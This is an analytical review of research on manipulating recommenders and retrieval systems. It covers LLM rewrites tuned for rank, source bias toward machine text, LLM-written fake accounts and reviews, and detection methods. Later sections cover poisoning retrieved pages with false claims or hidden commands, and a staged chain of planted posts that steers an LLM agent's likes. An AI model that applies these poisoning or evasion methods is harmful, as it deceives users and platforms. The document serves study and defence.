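In the LANCE experiments, more negative and neutral rewrites succeeded than positive ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that negative news attracts clicks by arousing curiosity, while neutral news is easier for a recommender to match to a topic. But the recommenders were already trained and frozen, and no one clicked on the rewrites, so any effect of curiosity must have come from earlier clicks on other articles with similar wording. GPT-4o sorted the rewrites into the three tones. The comparison counts successes, so a tone with more rewrites had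 more chances to succeed.

In online shops, by contrast, the paper says positive descriptions work better, but the evidence for this is mixed. Oh and colleagues' trained model added phrases such as "the highest quality" to descriptions that rose in rank, but on RecFormer, praise lowered exposure or left it unchanged.

Rewriting for rank can also change an article's politics. Zhao (2025), in *From Enhancement to Exploitation*, had Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o rewrite 300 articles to improve their rank on NAML while keeping their political slant. A classifier labelled each version as left, centre or right. Many of the rewrites that gained rank had changed label, though some of these changes may be classifier errors. Rewrites that kept their label tended to gain less. A rewrite can therefore stay on topic and pass a similarity check while taking a different political side.

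A platform that monitors only its overall accuracy would probably miss these rewrites. LANCE's 300 rewritten articles reduced the recommenders' accuracy by at most 0.12%, because nearly all the other articles were unchanged.

The rewriting is easier to detect from the wording itself, because LANCE's text is more predictable than the original news. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each token in the original and rewritten texts, and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. The network was right more than 70% of the time on the texts used by NAML, but did worse on those used by NRMS and LSTUR, which contained little more than a headline. It detected text from joint training more easily.

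The detector is too inaccurate for automatic blocking. If 100 of 10,000 articles were attacks, a detector that correctly classified about 70% of each kind would flag about 70 attacks and 2,970 honest articles. This detector was also trained on LANCE's output, so it might do worse on text from another attacker's model.

### Attacking an unfamiliar recommender

An attacker with no access to the target recommender could train on a different one. When Zhao and colleagues trained LANCE on one recommender and tested it on another, the average rank improved by between 408 and 1,395 places. Training on NAML improved the average rank on LSTUR by 1,395 places, almost as much as training on LSTUR itself (1,436). But training on LSTUR improved the average rank on NAML by only 983 places, about a third of the gain from training on NAML itself.

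All three recommenders used the same language model, BERT, to turn text into embeddings and had trained on the same news data, which may be why the attack carried over. Zhang and colleagues found that titles optimised for one recommender helped on another only if both were built on the same language model. Titles optimised for TALLRec, which uses Meta's LLaMA, raised the target products' scores on another LLaMA-based system but cut their exposure on RecFormer from 0.20% to 0.09% for sports goods. An attacker who guesses the underlying model wrong could therefore make an item harder to find.

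A simpler attack may work on recommenders in which an LLM judges the items directly. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that exploit a familiar human bias by adding a sentence to a product description, such as a claim that most customers choose the product. The added sentence can raise or lower the product's exposure, and it may be false.

None of these experiments ran on a live platform. The news data is from 2019, and the recommenders ranked every article in a single step. Large platforms usually draw up a shortlist first, and an item in 18,000th place would not be on it. Platforms also update their models and use signals other than text, such as an article's age and early clicks, which a rewrite affects only indirectly.

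Real publishers do get some feedback. They can see how many views each headline attracts, and many already test several headlines for the same story. View counts are slower and noisier than the exact ranks in these experiments, and they depend on readers' choices as well as the recommender's. But LANCE needs only pairs of rewrites in which one did better than the other, and a publisher with thousands of past headline tests already has similar data.

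## Do ranking systems favour machine-written text without an attack?

LLM text can rank well even when nobody has tuned it to the ranking system. In search experiments, systems that compare embeddings have often ranked an LLM's version of a document above the human original, even though both mean the same thing. Researchers call this source bias, and it could help a propagandist who knows nothing about recommenders. But its direction depends on the system's training data, and there is much less evidence of it in news recommendation than in search.

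### Two versions of the same document

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, were the first to measure the bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia texts, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and ran test queries through several search systems. Human judges compared a sample of 50 pairs from each collection and rated the two versions equally relevant in 98% to 100% of cases.

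Most of these systems were neural retrievers, which work like the toy recommender in the first section but with an embedding of the query in place of the user's. To compare the two kinds of text, Dai and colleagues used

$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{H - M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H + M)} \times 100\%$$

In the simplest case, H is the percentage of queries for which the human version of a correct document came first, and M is the same for the machine version. A negative result means that the system favours LLM text. Here are four systems on the scientific abstracts:

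| System | Human version first | LLM version first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| Contriever (compares embeddings) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| ANCE (compares embeddings) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| monoT5 (reorders BM25's shortlist) | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

BM25 may have favoured the originals because people also wrote the queries, in a similar style. It did not favour the originals when ChatGPT rewrote them, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also says that word-matching systems vary in which texts they favour.

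These percentages make the LLM's advantage look larger than it is. When Dai and colleagues tested the two collections separately, ANCE put a correct document first for 38.7% of queries on the human texts and 41.0% on the LLM texts. The gap grows when the texts are ranked together because two versions of one document get nearly the same score, so a tiny difference decides which comes first. Suppose article B from the toy recommender scores 0.53 and an LLM's paraphrase of it scores 0.54. The paraphrase always ranks above the original, but article A, at 0.74, still ranks above both.

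### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *PERPLEXITY-TRAP* that LLM text ranks higher than it should because it has low perplexity, and neural retrievers overrate text with low perplexity.

Their first evidence comes from changing an LLM's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At lower temperatures, Llama 2's rewrites had lower perplexity and received higher scores from ANCE. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections they tested, but it was calculated from the averages at each temperature, which hide most of the variation between individual documents.

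They then estimated the size of the effect. Simply comparing documents of high and low perplexity would mislead, because documents on different topics also differ in relevance. So they used authorship as what statisticians call an instrument, something that changes perplexity but is assumed to affect the score in no other way. With two kinds of author, the calculation comes down to

$$\text{effect of perplexity} = \frac{\text{average LLM score} - \text{average human score}}{\text{average LLM perplexity} - \text{average human perplexity}}$$

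If the LLM versions had an average score of 0.75 and an average perplexity of 20, and the originals averaged 0.70 and 30, the effect would be 0.05 / (−10), or −0.005 per point of perplexity. Wang and colleagues made 18 such estimates, for six retrievers on each of three collections. Ten were negative and statistically significant, and none was significantly positive.

The method's weak point is its assumption that authorship affects scores only through perplexity. The ratio is negative whenever LLM versions have higher scores and lower perplexity, whatever the reason for the higher scores. An LLM might also cut digressions or use more standard terms, and if that raised the scores, the method would still attribute the whole gain to perplexity. Dai and colleagues had already found one such difference in LLM rewrites, whose embeddings were more concentrated on a few main topics.

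Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Neural retrievers usually start as language models such as BERT, which learn to predict missing words, and developers then fine-tune them to match queries with documents. For a relevant document, the theorem says that

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{search}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{words}}}{\partial d}$$

where d stands for the embeddings of the document's words, the two L's are the losses for matching queries and for predicting words, K contains only positive numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. A small change to the embeddings that makes the words easier to predict therefore also raises the document's score.

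The proof requires three conditions:

1. The average embedding of a relevant document points in the same direction as the query's.
2. The matrix W that turns embeddings back into words satisfies WWᵀ = I, which roughly means that its rows don't overlap.
3. Fine-tuning leaves the link between embeddings and words intact.

The third condition matters most here, because it rules out the possibility that fine-tuning itself creates the bias.

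*Cocktail* (2024) reports more than 1,000 search experiments, in which neural retrievers that ranked documents more accurately also tended to have more source bias. The theory would explain this pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, a better language model makes a better retriever but also one that is more sensitive to perplexity.

### Truth decay in a simulated news feed

Source bias would do the most harm in a news feed if it helped fake news more than real news. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does, using GossipCop, a collection of fact-checked celebrity stories and the Twitter posts that shared them. They treated tweets, retweets and comments as signs that a user had read a story, which gave them 46,910 interactions by 5,000 users.

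They defined four levels of LLM involvement:

| Level | What the LLM does | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, a person writes the story | Real and fake news |
| L1 | Paraphrases a human story | Real and fake news |
| L2 | Rewrites a human story to be more convincing | Fake news only |
| L3 | Writes a new story from a title and some main sentences | Fake news only |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 each produced 14,248 real and 13,776 fake stories, about 56,000 in all. Human annotators compared 400 of them with the originals. All the L1 and L2 stories in the sample described the same event as the original, as did 90% to 92% of the L3 stories.

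The recommenders were LSTUR and NRMS, two of the three that Zhao and colleagues attacked with LANCE. Each user's list had 20 human-written stories, half of them real. To compare real and fake news, Hu and colleagues define

$$\text{relative real advantage} = \frac{\text{real} - \text{fake}}{\text{fake}} \times 100\%$$

where "real" and "fake" are, for example, the shares of the top five places that each kind of news fills. With only human-written news, LSTUR gave real stories 56.62% of these places and fake ones 43.37%. The difference is 13.25, and 13.25 / 43.37 is an advantage of 30.55%.

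Hu and colleagues then added an LLM version of every story to the list, while the users' histories and the training data stayed human-written. With Llama's L2 fakes, real news filled 49.80% of the top five places and fake news 50.20%, and real news's advantage fell to −0.80%. They call this loss "truth decay".

A fall from 30.55% to −0.80% sounds like a collapse, but it moved real news from an average of 2.83 of the top five places to 2.49, or about a third of one place. The effect also varied a lot:

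| LLM and recommender | Human news only | L1 fakes added | L2 fakes added | L3 fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LSTUR | 30.55% | 13.51% | −0.80% | 13.70% |
| Llama 3.1, NRMS | 27.38% | 9.42% | −0.58% | 8.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LSTUR | 30.55% | 16.92% | 10.72% | 22.99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, NRMS | 27.38% | 13.58% | 3.92% | 26.30% |

L2 fakes reduced real news's advantage the most in every row, even though the LLM has more freedom at L3. GPT-4o-mini's L3 fakes lowered that advantage on NRMS by only 1.08 percentage points.

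Hu and colleagues also put LLM-written stories into users' reading histories. Real news's advantage fell further as the share of Llama's L2 or L3 stories grew, but GPT-4o-mini's stories made little difference, and at L3 the advantage rose slightly. Finally, they retrained the recommenders on data containing LLM stories. As the share of these stories grew, real news's position stayed stable at L1, its lead shrank and sometimes reversed at L2, and fake news eventually overtook it at L3. L2 had been the most harmful level before the recommenders trained on such stories, but L3 was the most harmful afterward.

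### Problems with the comparison

Part of the first drop probably comes from the longer lists. The human-only figures cover the top 5 of 20 stories, while the others cover the top 5 of 40, which is a stricter cut. Real news already had a smaller lead near the top of the human-only lists. On LSTUR, its lead was 37.47% in the top ten places, 30.55% in the top five, and 19.15% when higher places within the top five counted for more.

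If the LLMs had copied every story unchanged, the top five would contain both copies of the first two stories and one copy of the third. Assuming real news's share rises steadily from first place to fifth, the published figures imply that real news would then have an advantage of only about 4% on LSTUR and 1% on NRMS. By this rough estimate, only Llama's L2 fakes left real news worse off than the longer list alone would have.

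Comparing the levels avoids this problem, since all those lists had 40 stories. But the L2 and L3 tests also treat real and fake news differently. At L1, the LLM paraphrased both kinds, and real news still ranked higher. With Llama and LSTUR, paraphrased real stories filled 27.54% of the top five places and paraphrased fakes 23.77%. At L2, only the fakes got the more convincing rewrite, because Hu and colleagues worried that such a rewrite could make a true story false. A newsroom could rewrite its stories with an LLM in the same way and check the results, and those stories might then regain the places that real news lost.

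Before retraining, L3 fakes ranked below the human-written fakes they were based on in all four combinations of LLM and recommender. On NRMS, for example, GPT-4o-mini's L3 fakes filled 19.95% of the top places, compared with 24.24% for the human-written ones.

The retraining result is harder to attribute to other causes, because the lists stayed the same length while the share of LLM stories grew. But it depends on the assumption that people would have shared the LLM's version of a story exactly as they shared the original. The simulation also gave every user as many fake stories as real ones, so fakes were far more common than in most news feeds.

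Hu and colleagues explain truth decay by perplexity, as measured with BERT, which both recommenders use to process text. Among human-written stories, real news had lower perplexity than fakes. Among LLM stories, the fakes had lower perplexity than real news, and their perplexity fell further at each level. By this explanation, L3 fakes should have done the most damage from the start, but they didn't. Hu and colleagues also froze BERT's parameters, so a story's perplexity was the same before and after retraining. The rise of L3 fakes must therefore have come mainly from what the rest of the recommender learned.

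### Fine-tuning can reverse the preference

The retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that people have marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before this step and after different kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the relative difference for Contriever, where positive numbers mean a preference for human text.

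| Contriever's fine-tuning | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human texts from the same collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| LLM rewrites of those texts | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The same retriever went from favouring human text to favouring LLM text after training on MS MARCO. The Wikipedia figures are more reliable because they come from 7,830 queries. The scientific abstracts had only 300 queries, and +19.9% means the human version came first for about 83 of them and the LLM version for about 68, a difference that could be due to chance.

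The effect is clearest in Contriever and less consistent in the other retrievers. Xion and Nejdl say that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards LLM text. In their figures for first place, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured LLM text after fine-tuning, but in three of the eight, fine-tuning had weakened or reversed an existing preference for it. On scientific abstracts, for example, E5's preference for LLM text weakened from −117.2% to −37.7%. Two of the four retrievers also became much worse at finding the right abstract, so their preferences are weak evidence about a working search engine.

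Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure perplexity from the retriever's own embeddings. For every query, they checked whether the version of the correct passage with lower perplexity also got the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On scientific abstracts, it happened 42.2% of the time for Contriever before fine-tuning and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, and E5 also stayed close to chance or below it.

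Fine-tuning may have changed the embeddings so much that BERT's old layer no longer decodes them properly, which would make the perplexity figures unreliable. But the theorem's third condition would then fail, because it requires the link between embeddings and words to survive fine-tuning. The result is therefore evidence against the theorem either way, though it doesn't rule out every effect of predictable wording.

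### What is left of the perplexity explanation

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, attribute less of the bias to perplexity. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM text in all 70 retriever-collection combinations, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. Fine-tuning three of these eight on MS MARCO moved them towards LLM text in 34 of 42 combinations. LLM passages were often shorter than the originals, but the bias remained when the researchers made them longer.

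They trace the bias to how retrievers are trained. For each query, training adjusts the retriever to score one relevant passage above some irrelevant ones. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity on average than the rest of the collection, and slightly more specific vocabulary. LLM rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to use these traits as a shortcut for judging relevance, which also favours LLM text, just as a fake-news detector can learn to treat a sober tone as a sign that a story is true.

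To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages relevant to other queries, both sides of each comparison had a similar style, and LLM text filled about 51% of the top five places, weighted towards higher ranks. The figure was about 55% when the irrelevant passages came from a search of the wider collection. The less biased retriever was also less accurate, so the trade-off in *Cocktail* may come partly from training data. They acknowledge that changing the irrelevant passages also changes how hard the training task is, so style may not explain the whole difference.

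Perplexity itself correlated only weakly with the scores (−0.021 to −0.033 over about 57.6 million query-document pairs), accounting for at most about 0.1% of their variation. Such a weak link could still affect which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher, because their scores are so close, but it would rarely lift a passage above one whose topic better matches the query.

This is compatible with the much stronger correlation that Wang and colleagues found across temperatures, because averaging over many rewrites removes the topic differences that dominate individual scores. LLM rewrites are usually more predictable than the originals, and retrievers trained on common search data tend to score predictable text slightly higher. Little evidence supports the stronger claims that every retriever built on a language model inherits this preference or that perplexity is the main cause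 of the bias.

### From search to news

If source bias is learned from training data, findings about search may not carry over to news recommenders, which learn from clicks instead of relevance labels. The direction of the bias would depend on how the articles people click differ from those they ignore. In celebrity news, people might click on breathless headlines, which LLMs don't write by default.

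The direct evidence from news is mixed. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, LLM stories made up half of each list and filled between 50.4% and 55.3% of the top five places across 12 tests. This advantage was much smaller than in most of Dai and colleagues' search experiments. In the LANCE experiments, which used a different dataset, GPT-4o's rewrites ranked worse on average than the originals on both LSTUR and NRMS, two recommender designs that favoured LLM text in the simulation.

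Real feeds also mostly contain different stories, whereas a test list contains both versions of every story, so even a tiny score advantage can raise a fake's rank. In a real feed, an extra 0.01 does little for a fake story about a library if the reader's preference for football gives football stories a score 0.2 higher. Source bias should matter most when many outlets cover the same event in similar words, because the competing stories then have similar scores.

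Retraining could strengthen the bias. Contriever came to favour LLM text after training on it, and the L3 fakes became most harmful once they were in the recommenders' training data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also cites a study in which source bias grew as recommenders were trained on AI-generated content. A platform that regularly retrains on its own feed could therefore come to favour LLM text, even if it didn't at launch and nobody attacked it.

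## What can planted reviews, accounts and web pages do to a recommender?

Besides an item's own text, recommenders learn from users' reviews and activity, which an attacker can also fake. In experiments on small datasets, a few dozen fake accounts with LLM-written reviews put a product in the top ten for a quarter of users or more. A single planted text can also end up in the advice of chatbots that look up products or web pages before answering. It is much less clear how well either attack would work on a large live platform.

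### Fake customers

Suppose a shop predicts how Dana would rate a torch by averaging the torch ratings of customers with similar tastes. Customers count as similar if their ratings of three other products are all within one star of hers.

| Account | Tent | Stove | Boots | Torch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Amir | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Beth | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
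| Fake 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Without the fakes, only Amir and Beth count, and the prediction is 1.5 stars. With the fakes, it rises to (2 + 1 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.25, which may be enough for the shop to recommend the torch to Dana. Researchers call this change of 1.75 stars the prediction shift.

This is a shilling attack. The torch is the target item, and the other products that the fake accounts rate are filler items. The filler ratings disguise the fake accounts and also make their ratings resemble Dana's. Without that resemblance, the shop would ignore the fake accounts when it makes her recommendations, as it ignores Carl's. An attacker can also give the target the lowest rating, for example to hurt a competitor.

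*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several older attacks that choose filler items and ratings by simple rules. A random attack rates randomly chosen items near the shop's overall average, and an average attack uses each item's own average. A bandwagon attack also gives top ratings to the most popular items, so that the fake accounts share items with as many customers as possible. The resulting accounts resemble one another and contain purchases that don't fit together, and detectors look for both signs.

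### Personas, matching reviews and teamwork

Gu and colleagues use an LLM to give each fake account a personality. Their attack, Agent4SR, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini describes the target item and invents a customer who would like it, with an age, a job, interests and reviewing habits.
2. The program asks the LLM whether such a customer really would choose the item, and replaces the persona if the answer is no.
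3. The LLM picks a varied group from the personas that pass.
4. Each account gives the target a top rating and a favourable review.
5. It then goes through the other items that the shop displays, and rates and reviews those that suit its persona. The LLM sees some of the account's earlier ratings and reviews, which helps to keep its opinions consistent.

Reviews of filler items also help to promote the target. If the target is a computer monitor, a fake review of a game controller might call it a "peripheral device" and "deeply immersive", because those words fit the monitor too. A recommender that uses review text may then predict that people who buy the controller would like the monitor. The fake review can still describe the controller accurately.

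Agent4SR needs no data from inside the shop. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, assume that the attacker has collected the shop's ratings and reviews, many of which are public. Their attack, RAGAN, imitates the rating patterns of real customers, preferably ones who bought products like the target. For each fake review, it retrieves three real reviews as examples for the LLM, looking for detailed ones about similar-looking products with the same star rating. It also tells the LLM to write from a particular point of view, such as that of a price-conscious customer. The attacker tests the fakes on a practice recommender and a practice detector, and adjusts them until they sway the recommender and get past the detector.

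In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) coordinate the fake accounts with a system called AGAS, in which one LLM directs the group over 18 rounds. In each round, the LLM has every account promote the target, rate ordinary items as cover, test how the recommender reacts, or do nothing. It tracks the target's rank in the recommendations the fake accounts receive. If progress stalls or the accounts start to look alike, it slows the campaign or pauses the most suspicious accounts. AGAS works through ratings and doesn't depend on reviews.

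The table shows how many real users had the target in their top ten after each attack, next to the best result from a rival attack in the same test.

| Attack | Fake accounts | Recommender uses | Data | Users shown the target | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4SR | 172 (5% of users) | Ratings | Amazon books | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Agent4SR | 172 (5%) | Ratings and reviews | Amazon books | 1.1% | 0.7% |
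| RAGAN | 43 (3%) | Ratings | Amazon musical instruments | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| RAGAN | 43 (3%) | Ratings and reviews | Amazon musical instruments | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| AGAS | Not stated | Ratings | MovieLens films | 4.0% | 1.4% |

These datasets are small, which makes the attacks look more powerful than they would be in a big shop. The average book in Agent4SR's data had about 12 ratings, so 172 fake customers gave the target about 15 times as many ratings as a typical book. RAGAN's 43 accounts gave its target nearly four times the usual number of reviews. In a shop with ten million customers, adding 3% fake accounts would mean creating 300,000.

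A very small number of fake accounts can be enough to manipulate a recommender that has little data. With fakes equal to 0.5% of users, or about seven accounts, RAGAN put the target item in the top ten for 33% of users on the recommender that reads reviews, compared with none without an attack. Customers the shop knows little about may also be easier to influence. Gu and colleagues found that the target tended to reach a larger share of the least active fifth of users than of users as a whole.

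Of the two attacks that write reviews, RAGAN did very well against recommenders that read them, while Agent4SR did far worse against such recommenders than against the one in the table that used only ratings. The two attacks were tested on different recommenders and data, and the attackers also had different knowledge. RAGAN practised on a recommender of the same general kind as its target, using the shop's own data. With only half of that data, it reached 52% of users, down from 56%.

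Reviews did help Agent4SR. On one recommender that uses review text, Agent4SR's share fell from 1.12% to 0.78% when the filler reviews no longer repeated the target's features. It fell by the same amount when the LLM assigned personas at random instead of fitting them to the target.

LLM attacks don't always beat older rule-based ones. A segmented attack, which gives top ratings to a few selected items and the lowest ratings to random filler, tied with Agent4SR on books and beat it on pet supplies, reaching 11.6% of users compared with 9.3%. AGAS's lead is also uncertain. In Nguyen and colleagues' main results, it reached three times as many users as AgentSA, the version of Agent4SR that Gu and colleagues published in 2026 as *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. But when Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks on GPT-5.1 in another comparison, AGAS reached 4.1% and AgentSA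 3.5%. They don't explain why the gap is so much smaller.

### Do the fakes escape detection?

The evidence on stealth is weaker than the evidence on promotion. Agent4SR's accounts were harder for two detectors to identify than those of older attacks, but the detectors used only ratings, so the test doesn't show whether the reviews would expose the accounts.

Yang and colleagues didn't test RAGAN against an independent detector. They reported that fake and real accounts overlapped on a plot, but the plot used numbers from RAGAN's own practice detector, which the attack had learned to fool. They also reported that RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than those of an earlier attack that used GPT-2, but low perplexity is a doubtful sign of stealth, since it helped expose LANCE's rewrites. One of RAGAN's five-star reviews, for a guitar tuner, is about 170 words long and praises almost every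 feature. Many shoppers might believe it, since people are bad at spotting fake reviews, but software could look for that pattern.

AGAS seems to have evaded all five detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested. On the MovieLens data, one detector caught 89% to 92% of the accounts from three earlier attacks but only 34.5% of AGAS's. But that detector's other results on AGAS are strange. Only 36% of the accounts it flagged were fake, and its overall accuracy was 38.5%, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. Together with the 34.5%, these figures imply that about half the accounts in the test were fake and that the detector flagged about 58% of the real users.

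The same arithmetic for the three earlier attacks implies that only about a third of the accounts were fake, so the tests may not be comparable. A real platform would also have a much smaller share of fake accounts. AGAS may well be harder to detect than the earlier attacks, but these figures don't show by how much.

All three attacks ran on stored data. AGAS's repeated adjustments would take longer in a real shop because the attacker would have to wait for the recommender to respond to each round of ratings. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which shilling attacks succeeded against live systems (YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp), but these are not evidence about the newer LLM methods.

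### Checking whether an account makes sense

LLMs can also help defend recommenders. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that checks whether one person could plausibly have chosen everything in an account's history.

The detector starts with two filters that need little computation. One flags accounts that behave almost identically to another account, and the other flags accounts that have chosen an unusually large share of unpopular items. A small LLM with 1.5 billion parameters then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged account's history and labels the account real or fake. Li and colleagues trained this LLM with rewards for correct labels and a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for labelling a real one fake.

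They tested it on films, news and clothing, with fake accounts equal to 1% of real users:

| Data | Fakes caught | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 100% | 0.07% |
| Microsoft News | 99.4% | 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% |

These are averages over six attacks. The detector also caught 97% to 100% of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data. A much larger LLM, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, caught 86% to 93% without special training, so most of the ability to spot an implausible history does not depend on that training.

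Even such low error rates would affect some honest customers. In a clothing shop with 10,000 real customers and 100 fakes, SemanticShield would catch nearly all the fakes but also flag about 51 real people, a third of all those flagged. LoRec, a gentler response described by Wang and colleagues, uses an LLM to estimate how likely each account is to be fraudulent, then gives suspicious accounts less weight when the recommender trains. A real customer it wrongly suspected would lose some influence on recommendations but could keep using the shop.

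None of the eight attacks in the SemanticShield tests used an LLM, so its near-perfect scores don't show whether it can detect Agent4SR or AGAS. Agent4SR chooses filler items to fit a persona, which should remove much of the incoherence that SemanticShield looks for. AGAS is designed to keep its accounts from overlapping, which might get them past the similarity filter. SemanticShield's LLM never examines an account that passes both filters. The results with unfamiliar attacks are encouraging, and it may still be possible to train SemanticShield on LLM personas, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

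As with LANCE's rewrites, a platform would get little warning from monitoring its recommender's accuracy. The recommenders that Li and colleagues attacked kept about 96% or more of their normal accuracy.

### How a planted text becomes advice

Some recommenders answer in sentences instead of displaying a ranked list. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant texts and gives them to an LLM before it answers. Suppose an imaginary clothing brand, Tarnwick, publishes a page claiming that its rain jacket won an independent test of 40 jackets. No such test took place. Here is how the claim could reach a customer:

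1. A customer asks which jacket to buy for hill walking.
2. The system retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's, perhaps the top five. Tarnwick's page is one of them.
3. It puts the five texts into the LLM's prompt together with the question.
4. The LLM writes an answer based on the prompt. A test win is an obvious reason to recommend a jacket, so the answer says that Tarnwick's came first.

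The customer may never see the page. The claim, which would look like advertising on Tarnwick's own site, looks like the result of research in the chatbot's answer.

The attack works only if the system retrieves the planted page and the LLM then recommends the product. If the system retrieves Tarnwick's page for 20 of every 100 questions about jackets, and the LLM recommends the jacket in half of those cases, 10 customers get the advice. Doubling either rate would double that number. But wording that helps at one stage may do little at the other. Mentioning hills and rain may get the page retrieved, while the invented test may do more to get the jacket recommended.

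The invented test is false evidence, meaning an untrue statement about the product that a person could also read and believe. A page can instead contain hidden instructions, such as a command to rank the jacket first. Developers can try to make an LLM ignore commands in the pages it retrieves, but it still needs information about jackets from those pages to answer. Defending against false evidence therefore means deciding which claims to trust, which is harder than recognising a command.

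Researchers have tested part of this process with films. *Poison-RAG* (2025) rewrote the tags that describe films in MovieLens. A follow-up, *A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025), used an LLM to rewrite the films' descriptions. The follow-up's recommender combines the embeddings of films a user has seen, giving more weight to recent ones, and retrieves films with similar descriptions. An LLM then reorders the retrieved films using their descriptions and a written summary of the user's tastes.

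They tried four kinds of rewrite. One adds emotional words such as "exhilarating", another borrows phrases from the descriptions of popular films, and a third does both. The fourth inserts a fixed phrase, such as the plainly false claim that an obscure film is the "winner of multiple Oscars". To push a popular film down, the attacker instead adds negative words or borrows phrases from the descriptions of unpopular films.

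Changing 10% of the words in a film's description was enough to promote or demote the film, and the recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed. The results depended on the film's popularity and on the model that computed the embeddings. Embeddings from Meta's LLaMA 3 were consistently easy to manipulate. With embeddings from an older OpenAI model, films were somewhat harder to demote but not to promote.

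The Oscar example wouldn't meet the 10% limit, because it adds a 13-word sentence to an 11-word description. A sentence of that length would need a description of about 130 words to stay within the limit. A shorter false claim would fit more easily, but it would also change the embedding less. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* concludes that platforms need to check where item text comes from, which would help against small edits that look harmless.

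These experiments measured how films moved in the rankings, not how often a chatbot repeats a false claim to a customer. An LLM's training data may also contain enough about a famous film to counter a claim about an invented award, but it would contain nothing about a jacket that came out last week.

### When an AI agent reads the feed

Research on question answering has studied the last steps, from the prompt to the answer, more closely. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a wrong answer among the documents a system retrieves and can lead the LLM to repeat it. The paper notes that most such research assumes the planted text has already reached the model. Its own experiments test whether a recommender would deliver that text.

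The victim is an LLM agent that manages someone's social media account and likes posts on that person's behalf. The attacker uses planted posts instead of fake accounts. The recommender gives each post the score

$$\text{score} = \text{sim}(\text{user}, \text{post}) \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recent likes})$$

where sim(user, post) measures how closely the post matches the user's profile, and the recent likes are normally the last five. Each like therefore raises the scores of similar posts.

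Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.8 to the user's profile and a planted post has only 0.6. Before the agent has liked anything, those are their scores, so the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose the agent has liked five posts almost identical to the planted one. The planted post's average similarity to them is close to 1, so its score rises to about 0.6 × (1 + 1) = 1.2. If ordinary posts are scattered evenly around the user's interests, the ordinary post's similarity to those likes is about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its score is then about 0.8 × (1 + 0.48) = 1.18, so the planted post ranks higher despite being less relevant to the user.

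There is a limit to how far this can go. If the weakest ordinary post on the recommender's shortlist has a similarity of s to the user's profile, a planted post needs at least

$$\frac{s}{2 - s^2}$$

to get onto the list. For s = 0.8 this is about 0.59. The attacker can't start that low, because the agent first has to see and like something similar. Xing and colleagues therefore plant a chain of posts in five stages. The first posts closely match the user's public biography, and each later stage matches it a little less while staying close to the stage before.

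The attack was tested on 50 simulated users, each with a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the recommender drew ten posts at random from its shortlist of 100, and the agent chose which to like. Six LLMs served in turn as the agent. The average round in which posts from the final stage first filled half the feed ranged from 179 to 247, depending on the LLM. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts made the shortlist even though they matched the user's profile too weakly to qualify on that basis alone.

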